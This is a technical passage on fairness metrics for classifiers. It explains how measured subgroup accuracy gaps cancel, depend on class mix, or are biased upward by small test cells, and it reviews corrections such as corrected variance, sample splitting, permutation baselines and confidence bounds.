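*Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) takes the gap before combining the classes. For each class, it finds the largest difference in recall between any two groups. It then reports the average of these differences over the classes (the mean class gap, which it calls Δ_A) and their maximum (the largest class gap, Δ_M).

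### Cancellation in the average odds difference

The average odds difference is a common fairness measure for classifiers with two labels. It compares an "unprivileged" group u with a "privileged" group p:

AOD = ½ × { [FPR(u) − FPR(p)] + [TPR(u) − TPR(p)] }

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Both differences keep their signs, so they can cancel.

Suppose recall is 90% for both classes in the privileged group and 70% for both in the unprivileged group. The unprivileged group's true positive rate is then 20 points lower, and its false positive rate is 20 points higher (30% rather than 10%). The average odds difference is ½ × (20 − 20) = 0, although the classifier is wrong three times as often about the unprivileged group. Even the pooled gap would be 20 points, whatever the class mix.

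The reason is that the false positive rate is 1 minus the recall of the negative class, which reverses the sign. Writing d(1) and d(0) for the signed differences in recall between the groups (u minus p) in the positive and the negative class,

AOD = ½ × [d(1) − d(0)]

The difference in class-averaged accuracy is ½ × [d(1) + d(0)], so the class gaps cancel when a group does worse in one class and better in the other. In the average odds difference, they cancel when a group does worse in both classes. With two groups, the mean class gap equals the larger of these two measures in absolute value, so the gaps don't cancel in either case.

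The signed measure is useful for checking whether a classifier gives one group the positive label more readily than another group with the same true classes. A lender worried about favouritism might want to know this. In the second example, with "cat" as the positive label, the classifier labels 90% of cats and 30% of dogs "cat" indoors, but only 70% and 10% outdoors. The average odds difference is 20 points, which correctly measures the classifier's greater lean towards "cat" indoors. But a value of zero doesn't mean that the groups have equal error rates.

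The documentation for AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, nevertheless gives the signed formula and says that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds". IBM's *Average odds difference in Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* (2023) describes the result as the difference in error rate between the groups, but in the example above that difference is 20 points and the formula gives 0. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the signed sum as the formula for equalized odds.

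*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) takes the absolute value of the whole sum, so gaps with opposite signs still cancel. It counts values below 0.1 as fair, and a classifier with 20 points less recall for one subgroup in both classes would get a perfect score. The paper's separate check on the difference in true positive rates would catch this case. *FairBalance* (2021) correctly states that equalized odds holds if the average odds difference and the difference in true positive rates are both zero.

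Fairlearn's developers discussed the problem in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, when a contributor proposed adding the measure to their package. One worried that a very low false positive rate could "make up" for a very high false negative rate, and said he would generally advise people to compute the two separately. Another noticed that AIF360's function lets the two differences cancel, whereas the proposed one took absolute values before averaging. A third was very surprised by the cancellation, and asked whether avoiding it wasn't the whole point of looking at the two rates separately instead of at overall accuracy.

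They added the choice between "worst_case" and "mean" to the existing equalized odds difference instead of creating a new function under the old name, so both options use unsigned gaps. This prevents the cancellation but only partly addresses the first developer's worry, because under "mean" a small gap in one class can still dilute a large gap in the other.

AIF360 also has an unsigned version, average odds error, which for two groups equals the mean class gap. The signed version is still in use. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of how much data auditors need, applies it to a public health model and treats 0 as parity. In April 2024, a user filed an issue with AIF360 complaining that the toolkit wrongly presents the measure as a relaxation of equalized odds.

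### Mean equalized odds with several classes

*Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (2022) extends the unsigned average to any number of classes and subgroups, under the name mean equalized odds:

MEO = max_i max_{a,b} ½ × ( |TPR_i(a) − TPR_i(b)| + |FPR_i(a) − FPR_i(b)| )

For each class and each pair of subgroups, the formula averages the difference in recall and the difference in false positive rate. Despite its name, the measure is the largest of these averages over all classes and pairs. With two classes and two subgroups, it equals the mean class gap.

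With three or more classes, class mix again affects the measured gap, because the false positive rate FPR_i pools all the classes other than i. It is the share of their examples that receive label i. Suppose a classifier labels 20% of dogs and no rabbits as cats, both indoors and outdoors. If dogs make up 80% of the photographs without cats indoors and 20% outdoors, the false positive rates for "cat" are 16% and 4%. Mean equalized odds is then at least 6 points, even if the confusion matrices for indoor and outdoor photographs are identical.

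*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion that avoids this. For each true class and each predicted label, it compares how often a subgroup's examples receive that label with the rate for all examples of the class. The true classes stay separate, so differences in class mix between subgroups cannot create a violation. But a limit on the distance from the overall rate is looser than the same limit on the class gap. If every subgroup's recall must be within 5 points of the overall recall, one subgroup can be 5 points above it and another 5 points below, giving a class gap of 10 points.

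### MacroStd

*Better May Not Be Fairer* (2022) uses standard deviations instead of best-minus-worst gaps, and compares the two orders of combining classes on the same models. It studies whether image classifiers rely on background colour. The researchers labelled the backgrounds of the 20,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which they used with 10 and 100 classes respectively, and named the results CIFAR10-B and CIFAR100-B. The labels are seven colours (green, grey, blue, white, black, brown and red) and a category for everything else.

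The label is the colour that covers most of the area around the object. If two colours cover about the same area, the label is the one farther away. If their distance is also similar, the annotator decides. Images go into "others" if no colour dominates, if the colour is not on the list, or if the object fills the picture. One person labelled all the images and checked them twice. Two others then reviewed 500 random images and agreed with 91.8% of the labels at first, and with more after discussion.

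The first of the paper's two measures, the weighted standard deviation, treats all cells as one collection:

σ_pooled = √( Σ_{c,g} n(c,g) × [s(c,g) − s̄]² / (N − 1) )

where N is the number of test images and s̄ is the overall accuracy. The second, MacroStd, starts from σ(c), the weighted standard deviation of the subgroup accuracies within class c, and takes the root mean square over the classes:

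MacroStd = √( (1/C) × Σ_c σ(c)² )

MacroStd measures the spread within each class, then combines the classes. A standard deviation is at most about half the distance between the highest and lowest values, so MacroStd is at most about half the root mean square of the class gaps. The two numbers therefore aren't directly comparable.

When all classes have the same number of test images, as in both CIFAR datasets, the two measures have a simple relation:

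σ_pooled² ≈ MacroStd² + (standard deviation of the class accuracies)²

The pooled measure adds the differences between classes to the differences within them. According to the paper, a high MacroStd suggests uneven performance across classes, but this relation shows that MacroStd leaves out differences between classes. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the class accuracies, calculated from the published figures using the same relation.

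The table shows CIFAR-10 results for ordinary training, four established ways of altering the training images, and the version of FlowAug with the best MacroStd. FlowAug, the researchers' own method, uses a generative model to change an image's overall style while keeping its content.

| Training | Accuracy | MacroStd | Pooled standard deviation | Standard deviation of class accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
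| Standard | 95.16% | 2.24 | 3.45 | 2.6 |
| Mixup | 95.96% | 2.17 | 3.02 | 2.1 |
| Cutout | 95.94% | 1.91 | 2.94 | 2.2 |
| Cutmix | 96.17% | 1.91 | 3.34 | 2.7 |
| AutoAug | 95.82% | 2.11 | 3.54 | 2.8 |
| FlowAug | 96.22% | 1.65 | 3.08 | 2.6 |

AutoAug scores better than standard training on MacroStd (2.11 against 2.24) but worse on the pooled standard deviation (3.54 against 3.45). This is because accuracy with AutoAug varies slightly less between backgrounds within a class, but more between classes (last column). Cutout and Cutmix tie on MacroStd, and differ by 0.4 points on the pooled measure only because accuracy is less even across classes with Cutmix. MacroStd is the more relevant measure for a study of backgrounds, since some classes would be harder than others even if backgrounds had no effect.

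The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that FlowAug is consistently better than the other methods. On CIFAR-10, eight of its ten versions have a lower MacroStd than all five alternatives, but on CIFAR-100 only five do. The differences are also small compared with the random error expected from cells that often hold only a few images.

### Whether a measure should correlate with accuracy

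The researchers also justify MacroStd by its correlation with accuracy across training methods. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is −0.89, compared with −0.78 for the pooled standard deviation. On CIFAR10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes, the correlations are −0.83 and −0.62. The researchers take the stronger correlations as evidence that MacroStd is the better indicator of both sensitivity to backgrounds and accuracy.

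The paper gives no correlations for CIFAR-100, but they can be calculated because it lists accuracy and both measures for 17 training methods on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, this calculation gives about −0.87 for MacroStd and −0.77 for the pooled measure, close to the published values. On CIFAR-100, the pooled measure has the stronger correlation, at −0.90 compared with −0.73 for MacroStd.

One training method also strongly affects these figures. It alters the content of the images instead of their style, which the researchers expected to do harm, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 74%, about 4 points below the next lowest. Without it, the correlations are −0.74 and −0.41 on CIFAR-10, and −0.52 and −0.59 on CIFAR-100. MacroStd still has the stronger correlation on one dataset but not on the other.

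Even a consistent result would be weak support, because a measure of unevenness is useful for showing what accuracy doesn't. If its correlation with accuracy were −1, it would rank models exactly as accuracy does, and the background labels would be unnecessary. Some negative correlation is likely anyway, since subgroup accuracies have less room to differ as they approach 100%.

A model's overall accuracy can also improve while its performance across subgroups becomes less even. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one subgroup supplied, for example, 90% of the training data and another 10%. When accuracy on the smaller subgroup was plotted against accuracy on the larger one, the models followed a curve instead of a straight line. The curve bent more when the training data contained a misleading correlation, such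 as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In some parts of the curve, models that did better on the larger subgroup consistently did worse on the smaller one. In those parts, a good measure of unevenness should rise as overall accuracy improves.

A better test would use models whose reliance on the background is known. A researcher could train classifiers on data with weaker and stronger links between class and background, then check which measure follows the strength of the link.

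### Subgroups that belong to one class

All the pooled measures of accuracy by subgroup assume that a subgroup occurs in several classes, but a dog breed occurs in only one. Every pug is a dog, so pooling pugs across classes leaves a single cell. The "pooled gap" between all breeds of dog and cat would then be the range of accuracy over all cells, which could be large merely because cats are harder to recognise than dogs. The gap between class-averaged accuracies is undefined, because no pugs are cats and so recall for cats can't be computed among pugs.

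Measures that start within each class still work. A developer can compute a class gap for dogs by comparing dog breeds and one for cats by comparing cat breeds, then take the mean, root mean square or maximum of the two. *Better May Not Be Fairer* does the same with MacroStd, using CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories as the classes and its 100 original classes as the subgroups. The paper presents this only as a conceptual exercise.

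When subgroups are defined separately for each class, some classes often have more of them than others, which makes the class gaps hard to compare. Suppose that in every class the true subgroup accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected gap still grows with the number of subgroups, from about 5.6 points with two to 11.6 with five and 15.4 with ten. Averaging the gaps therefore gives classes with many subgroups more influence, and the maximum will probably come from one of those classes.

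The best solution is to divide every class into the same number of subgroups, as in CIFAR-100, where each of the 20 broader categories contains five. Where that is impossible, a developer can use the average difference between two subgroups picked at random from the class. Its expected value does not depend on the number of subgroups, and for a class with two subgroups it equals the class gap. However, one failing subgroup among many affects this average much less than it affects the class gap. The standard deviation used in MacroStd partly solves the problem. Under the same assumptions, with subgroups of equal size, its typical value rises only from about 3.5 points with two subgroups to 4.7 with ten.

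### Empty cells

A class can also lack some of the shared subgroups. Three of the 80 cells in CIFAR10-B are empty because the test set contains no birds or ships on a red background and no airplanes in the "others" category. In CIFAR100-B, dolphins appear in only four of the eight categories, and one of those four has a single dolphin image.

A cell with no images has no accuracy, because the formula divides zero by zero. If software fills in a zero, the class gap for ships will be almost 100 points. It is safer to leave the cell out of the maximum and minimum. The weighted standard deviation leaves it out automatically, because its weight is zero.

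Leaving cells out can create a gap in measures that average the classes first, even when no class has one. If the photographs with a red background all show cats, the earlier classifier, which recognises 95% of cats and 65% of dogs on every background, has a class-averaged accuracy of 95% on red and 80% on every other background. That is a gap of 15 points, although both class gaps are zero. The first inequality in the order of five measures no longer holds, but the other three still do, provided that every measure uses the same non-empty cells and every class has at least one. A developer can compare backgrounds fairly by averaging over only the classes that appear on all of them, or by comparing two backgrounds at a time over the classes they share.

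If a class has test examples from only one subgroup, its gap is zero by definition because there is nothing to compare. Including such classes in the mean makes the classifier look more even than is justified. If five of ten classes have a gap of 20 points and the other five have only one subgroup each, the mean gap is 10 points over all ten classes but 20 over the five where a gap can be measured. The second figure is the right one to report, together with the number of classes left out.

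## Why small subgroups make gaps look larger than they are

Subgroup accuracies are measured on a test set, which is only a sample of the examples a classifier will be used on. A classifier that recognises 90% of all pugs might recognise 47 of the 50 pugs in one test set and 43 of the 50 in another. For a single subgroup, these errors cancel out over many test sets. They don't cancel out in the class gap, because it is calculated from the highest and lowest accuracies, and the highest is probably an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate.

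Suppose a class has eight subgroups with 50 test examples each, and the true accuracy is 90% in all of them, so the true gap is zero. The standard error of each subgroup accuracy, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, or 4.2 points

If eight independent values follow the same bell curve, the highest and lowest are 2.85 standard deviations apart on average. The expected class gap is therefore 4.2 × 2.85, or about 12 points. The bell curve is an approximation, but an exact calculation gives 11.9. On average, the luckiest subgroup scores about 96% and the unluckiest about 84%.

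The table gives the expected class gap, in points, for other test sets in which every subgroup has a true accuracy of 90%.

| Number of subgroups | 50 examples each | 200 examples each | 800 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 4.0 |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples. Dividing 400 examples into eight subgroups instead of two raises the expected gap from 2.4 to 12.1 points, because the highest and lowest values come from a larger set and each value is less precise. A finer division can also increase the true gap.

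On average, the measured gap is at least as large as the true gap. Let a be the subgroup with the highest true accuracy and b the one with the lowest. In every test set, the highest measured accuracy is at least as high as a's measured accuracy, and the lowest is at least as low as b's measured accuracy, so the measured gap is at least as large as the measured difference between a and b. That difference equals the true gap on average, because the measured accuracies of a and b are correct on average.

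The bias is greatest when the true accuracies are close together, because chance then determines which subgroups have the highest and lowest measured accuracy. If seven of the eight subgroups have a true accuracy of 90% and the other has 80%, the true gap is 10 points and the expected measured gap is about 16. The bias is therefore about 6 points, half of what it was when all eight were equal.

The expected gap also depends on accuracy, because the standard error is largest when the true accuracy is 50% and shrinks as it approaches 100%. With eight equal subgroups of 50, the expected gap is about 18 points if the true accuracy is 70%, but less than 9 if it is 95%. A more accurate classifier can therefore show a smaller gap than a less accurate one, even when neither has a true gap.

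### Averaging over many classes

In the eight-subgroup example, the measured gap for a single class has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across test sets. Averaging over ten classes reduces this to 1.1 points, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to 0.35. But the mean gap stays at about 12 points, because every class's gap is overestimated by the same amount on average. With a hundred classes, nearly every test set would give a mean gap between 11 and 13 points, and a developer could easily mistake this consistency for strong evidence of a real gap.

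The root mean square is slightly worse, at about 12.6 points, because squaring gives more weight to classes that happened to have large gaps. The maximum is much worse, because it adds a second selection, across classes, to the one already made within each class. By the normal approximation, the largest of ten class gaps is about 18 points on average, and the largest of a hundred is about 22, even though every true gap is zero.

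### Two trucks and 711 ships

Real cells can be far smaller than 50 examples. *Better May Not Be Fairer* gives the number of images in every cell of CIFAR10-B, its set of test photographs labelled by background colour. Each class has 1,000 images. The set includes 711 ships on blue backgrounds, but only four airplanes and two trucks on red ones. If the true accuracy in each of these cells is 95%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.8 percentage points for the ships, 11 for the airplanes and 15 for the trucks.

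Only two images show trucks on red, so accuracy there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the classifier's true accuracy is 95% on every background, there is about a 10% chance that it gets at least one of the two wrong, and a single mistake makes the class gap for trucks about 45 points or more. Deer have three tiny cells, with eight images on white, six in the "others" category and four on red. At the same true accuracy, there is about a 60% chance of at least one error among these 18 images, and one error is enough for a class gap of 12.5 points.

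### Bias in six measures

Other measures of spread have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them:

- the highest group accuracy minus the lowest
- the highest divided by the lowest
- the largest distance between any group and the average
- the mean distance from the average
- the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation
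- the generalized entropy index, which comes from research on economic inequality

Except for the variance, the researchers found all of these in earlier papers or software. Fairlearn, for example, offers the first two, and AIF360 uses the entropy index.

They proved that three of the measures are biased upward and tested all six by simulation. They divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, so each group had between about 33 and 1,000 people. They spaced the groups' true accuracies evenly from a chosen lower limit to 90% and drew the number of correct answers in each group at random, repeating this 1,000 times for each setting. Every measure was too high on average, even when all groups had the same true accuracy, and the bias grew with the number of groups.

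The bias can be very large. If the true accuracy is 90% in every group, a direct calculation gives an expected measured gap between the best and worst groups of about 2 points with five groups and 26 points with 150 groups.

Lum and colleagues note that a developer who overestimates a disparity may retrain the model to reduce it and needlessly lose accuracy for everyone. Overestimation also makes comparisons between attributes unreliable. If a developer divides the same people into 15 age groups and then into 40 languages, the classifier will tend to look more uneven across languages, even if the true spread is the same. The researchers add that this pattern depends on the groups being equal in size, and that an attribute with fewer groups could have the larger overestimate if some of those groups are tiny.

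### The corrected variance

The variance has one advantage over the other measures, because its bias has a simple formula. Suppose a class has G subgroups, and let e(g) be the standard error of the accuracy in subgroup g. Then

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/G) × Σ_g e(g)²

The bias is the average squared standard error, which a developer can estimate and subtract:

corrected variance = measured variance − (1/G) × Σ_g e(g)²

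In the eight-subgroup example, each squared standard error is 0.0018, or 18 in squared percentage points. The expected measured variance is also 18, so the corrected variance is zero on average, as it should be. Lum and colleagues trace the method to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran, and it later became popular for measuring how much results vary between medical or social studies.

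The researchers estimate the squared standard error as s(c,g) × [1 − s(c,g)] / n(c,g). This estimate works well for subgroups of 50, but is too small on average for tiny cells. If the classifier recognises both trucks on red, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though two images are not enough to prove an accuracy of 100%. Dividing by n(c,g) − 1 instead makes the estimate correct on average, but requires at least two examples in every cell.

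The corrected variance can be negative when the measured accuracies happen to be unusually close. Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing negative values with zero, which brings back a little upward bias because it corrects only underestimates. A developer with many classes should therefore average the corrected variances first, and only then replace a negative result with zero. Unlike the mean of the class gaps, this average approaches the true value as the number of classes grows.

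To check the correction, the researchers simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true accuracies were either all 80% or evenly spaced from 10% to 90%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the corrected variance was centred on the true value in all four combinations, while the uncorrected variance was always too high.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

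A corrected variance is still only an estimate, and developers usually use the bootstrap to judge how far off it might be. The bootstrap creates an artificial test set by drawing examples at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, until each subgroup has its original size. The developer computes the measure on many such sets and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of cases.

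Lum and colleagues found that it often did much worse, because the artificial test sets have two layers of random error. The real test set already differs from the truth, and drawing from it adds a second error of nearly the same size. If μ is the true accuracy of a subgroup with n examples, the variance of its accuracy in an artificial test set is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is almost twice the μ(1 − μ)/n that the correction subtracts. In the eight-subgroup example, the variance of the artificial accuracies is about 36 on average. The ordinary correction removes about 18, leaving about 18 when the true variance is zero. The correction cancels only the error the bootstrap introduced, so the interval is centred on the original, uncorrected variance.

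The researchers' solution is to subtract the larger quantity from each bootstrap result, which gives the double-corrected variance. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions of the four simulations.

| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
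| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups had no true differences, neither the uncorrected nor the corrected interval ever contained the true value. The doubly corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time when the groups differed, and more often than that when they didn't. The higher rate doesn't increase the risk of false alarms, but it suggests that the intervals may be too wide to detect small differences. The result applies to one simple version of the bootstrap, and the researchers recommend testing others.

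They then applied the method to the Adult income data. They trained a classifier on 70% of the 48,842 records and tested it on the rest, where it was 87.3% accurate overall. They compared five racial groups, eight ten-year age groups, and the 40 combinations of race and age. Some groups were very small. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test set, and people aged over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

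For recall among people earning more than $50,000, the uncorrected intervals lay entirely above zero for both race and age, so a developer using them would have concluded with high confidence that recall differed between the groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so they were consistent with equal recall.

Recall may still have differed between groups. The variance gives every group the same weight, so a few high earners over 85 can add enough uncertainty to hide a real difference between two large age groups. A developer should also compare the large groups directly.

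### Unstable gaps between occupations

The signed difference between two named subgroups has no upward bias, because nobody picks the subgroups for their extreme scores, but it can still be very unreliable. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) measured how much the gender gap for each occupation varies between samples of the Bias in Bios data. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies), keeping the proportions of men and women in every occupation the same. They trained a language model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest.

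With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, recall was lower for female surgeons than for male surgeons in most samples, but higher in some. A developer with only one sample could have found a gap in either direction. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 are in the test set. If their recall is about 55%, its standard error is about 13 points. With 120,000 biographies, the test set has about 184 female surgeons and the standard error falls below 4 points.

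Results also vary between samples partly because each sample produced a different model, and smaller training sets usually make models less consistent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the instability a larger test set alone would remove. Samples of 120,000 from a collection of about 390,000 also overlap a good deal, so the largest samples probably look more consistent than independent ones would.

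Jourdan and colleagues suggest that for small samples, developers use the demographic parity difference, which here compares the shares of men and women whom the model labels as surgeons. This measure varied much less. But few people of either sex are surgeons, so both shares are small and the difference between them has little room to vary in percentage points. The measure also ignores whether the labels are correct. The researchers acknowledge that sample size alone may be a poor reason to switch measures.

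### Minimum sizes

The simplest remedy is to ignore cells below a minimum size. This prevents the worst cases, such as a gap that depends on two trucks, but it doesn't remove the bias. The eight subgroups of 50 would all pass a minimum of 50 and still have an expected gap of 12 points. To reduce that to 3 points, each subgroup would need about 800 examples.

Setting a minimum subgroup size removes the rarest subgroups from the results, although they are often the reason for measuring gaps. In CIFAR10-B, a minimum of 50 images would remove 27 of the 77 non-empty cells. Those 27 cells hold only 5.8% of the images, but without them cats and dogs would be the only classes left with red backgrounds. A minimum of ten would remove nine cells. Jourdan and colleagues had to leave 15 of the 28 occupations out of one comparison because, in at least one sample, the model predicted the occupation for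 no men or for no women.

Current medical benchmarks have the same difficulty. In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect eye disease on ten collections of retinal photographs. They could compare age and sex groups on only the three where the recorded information, labels and subgroup sizes allowed it.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object on moral grounds to lower standards for small groups. They criticise a method by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing the result with a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the classifier is wrong about every member. A minimum cell size likewise exempts every smaller subgroup. Under both rules, a developer can also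 get a better result by collecting fewer examples of a group on which the classifier does badly.

Merging small subgroups keeps their examples in the analysis, but it can hide the failure of one part behind the success of another.

### Splitting the test set

A developer can remove the upward bias by using one set of data to choose the best and worst subgroups and another to measure the gap between them. The developer randomly splits each subgroup into two halves, uses the first halves to find the best and worst subgroups, and uses the second halves to measure the difference in accuracy between those two. Luck in the first halves may affect which subgroups the developer chooses, but it doesn't affect their accuracy in the second halves.

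This method understates the true gap on average. The chosen subgroups may not be the ones with the highest and lowest true accuracies, and if they aren't, their true difference can't be larger than the true gap. In the earlier example with seven subgroups at 90% and one at 80%, each half has 25 examples per subgroup. Choosing subgroups from the first half picks out the weak one only a little more than half the time, so the average estimate is about 5 points, while the true gap is 10.

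Each accuracy measured on the second half also has a larger standard error because it uses half as many examples. The developer can swap the halves, repeat the measurement and average the two results. The averaged estimate varies less, but its expected value is no higher.

### Shuffling the subgroup labels

Shuffling the subgroup labels across the whole test set gives an estimate of how large a gap would appear by chance. Within one class, the developer leaves each example marked as right or wrong and randomly reassigns the subgroup labels, keeping every subgroup the same size. Any difference between the shuffled subgroups is due to chance. Averaging the gaps over a thousand shuffles gives a no-gap baseline, which is about 12 points in the eight-subgroup example.

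The baseline accounts for cells of very different sizes without assuming a normal distribution. It also works for an aggregate gap. The developer shuffles the subgroup labels within every class, computes the mean or maximum gap over the classes, and repeats the process. The shuffles stay within each class because mixing classes, such as cats and dogs, would turn differences between classes into differences between subgroups.

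The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the measured one estimates how likely a gap that large would be if the true gap were zero. If only ten in a thousand shuffles produce one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Statisticians call this a permutation test, and DiCiccio and colleagues applied such tests to fairness in 2020.

For MacroStd on CIFAR10-B, a formula gives the baseline without shuffling. The baseline is about 1.7 points for the ordinary classifier and 1.5 for the best version of FlowAug. The published values are 2.24 and 1.65, so chance could account for most of both.

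Subtracting the baseline from the measured gap removes too much when a real gap exists. With seven subgroups at 90% and one at 80%, the expected measured gap is about 16 points and the baseline is about 12.5. Subtracting leaves about 4 points, but the true gap is 10. The table compares the average results of the approaches for eight subgroups of 50.

| Approach | All eight at 90% | Seven at 90%, one at 80% |
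|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0 points | 10 points |
| Measured gap | 12 points | 16 points |
| Split test set | 0 points | 5 points |
| Measured gap minus baseline | 0 points | 4 points |

If negative values are kept, the corrected variance is right on average in both cases, but it estimates the variance between subgroups rather than the gap. In the second case, the true variance is 12.5, a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Shuffling is better for testing whether any gap exists, and the corrected variance is better for estimating the typical spread. None of these methods gives an unbiased estimate of the class gap.

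### Optimistic and pessimistic bounds

A developer can report a range instead of a single estimate. Himmelreich and colleagues propose this for groups defined by combining several attributes, which quickly become small as attributes are added. In one of their examples, a modest list of attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, produces 2,592 groups.

For a group with accuracy s and n examples, they calculate

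s ± 1.64 × √[s(1 − s)/n]

The optimist assumes that the model meets a standard until the data show otherwise, and reports the lowest upper limit of any subgroup. The pessimist assumes that the model fails until the data show that it passes, and reports the lowest lower limit. Suppose the weakest of eight subgroups has 42 correct answers out of 50, or 84%, with a lower limit of 75.5% and an upper limit of 92.5%. If both limits are the lowest of any subgroup, the optimist can accept a claim of 92.5% accuracy in every subgroup, while the pessimist accepts only 75.5%.

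Himmelreich and colleagues deliberately apply these bounds to the level of accuracy because they think a model should be good enough for every group, even if it is not equally good for all. A developer can also use the ranges to check a gap. If the strongest subgroup has 48 correct answers out of 50, or 96%, its lower limit is 91.5%. This is below the weakest subgroup's upper limit, so the two subgroups could be equally accurate despite the measured gap of 12 points.

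The simple version ignores the number of groups, as the researchers acknowledge. Each limit has about a 5% chance of being wrong, so with eight independent subgroups, the chance that at least one is wrong is about a third. The formula also fails for tiny groups. If a classifier recognises both trucks on red, the calculated range has no width and the lower limit on accuracy is 100%, whereas an exact calculation gives a lower limit of 22%.

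The two bounds create different incentives. More test data narrows the range, which tends to raise the pessimist's figure and lower the optimist's. A developer judged by the optimist's figure might therefore prefer not to collect more data about a weak group. In experiments on 18 datasets, both figures tended to rise as the researchers added data. But the researchers also used the added data to train the models, which made the models more accurate, so the experiments don't show the effect of a larger test set alone.

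### The number of examples needed to detect a gap

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn the problem round and use the required sample size as the measure of bias. If a small test is enough to detect a difference between two groups, they count the classifier as more biased than one that needs a large test. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂, they use the standard approximation

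N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

N is the number of examples needed from each group. The constants z_α and z_β set the allowed error rates, which the researchers chose to be 5% for false alarms and 10% for missing a real difference. Changing these rates multiplies every N by the same factor, so the ranking of classifiers stays the same.

| Error rates | Difference | Examples needed per group |
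|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | 42 |

The new measure treats the same 10-point difference as more serious when errors are rare, so it can rank systems differently than the difference alone would. The researchers compared five face-recognition systems using published results. For Asian faces, one system's true positive rate was 65.0% for women and 79.8% for men. This was the largest difference of the five, but the system had the second-highest N, so the new measure ranked it second least biased.

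The measure doesn't correct for upward bias in the gap. In the eight-subgroup example, the luckiest and unluckiest subgroups have measured error rates of about 4% and 16%. The formula gives an N of 97 for that pair, although the true rates are equal and no number of examples would reveal a difference. The formula also covers only two groups, and a developer who picks the best and worst of eight after seeing the results needs stronger evidence than one who chose two groups in advance.

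The formula is more useful for planning a test set. Distinguishing a subgroup with 90% accuracy from one with 80% takes 213 examples from each, more than four times the 50 in the example. Distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 740 from each.

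## What a small or a large gap says about a model

A gap that persists on a large test set shows that a model's accuracy differs between subgroups. Even when the gap is measured exactly, it can be wrong to infer, as people often do, that a model with a small gap is robust or that one with a large gap relies on a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph.

### Levelling down

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of one subgroup of a class and 70% of another. The table compares it with two possible replacements, assuming the subgroups are equal in size.

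| | Better subgroup | Worse subgroup | Average | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Replacement A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Replacement B | 98% | 75% | 86.5% | 23 points |

Replacement A removes the gap without helping either subgroup, which is called levelling down. Replacement B is better for both subgroups but has a wider gap than the original, so a developer who looked only at the gap would choose A and reject B.

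Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, call this a "race to the bottom" and set a condition to rule it out. For every group g,

expected loss of the new model in g ≤ expected loss of the ordinarily trained model in g

Replacement B meets the condition, but A does not. The researchers compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. They tuned each method and averaged five runs. Their "Gap" is the pooled gap between two groups, such as men and women. Their "Worst" is the accuracy of the less accurate group, not of the worst cell, so adding the two figures gives the better group's accuracy.

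| Dataset and training | Better group | Worse group | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 90.5% | 83.8% | 6.8 points |
| CelebA, GapReg | 89.1% | 83.2% | 5.9 points |
| FairFace, ordinary | 67.2% | 66.3% | 0.9 points |
| FairFace, RandAug | 69.1% | 67.7% | 1.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 87.1% | 84.2% | 2.9 points |
| Waterbirds, Mixup | 89.4% | 86.0% | 3.4 points |

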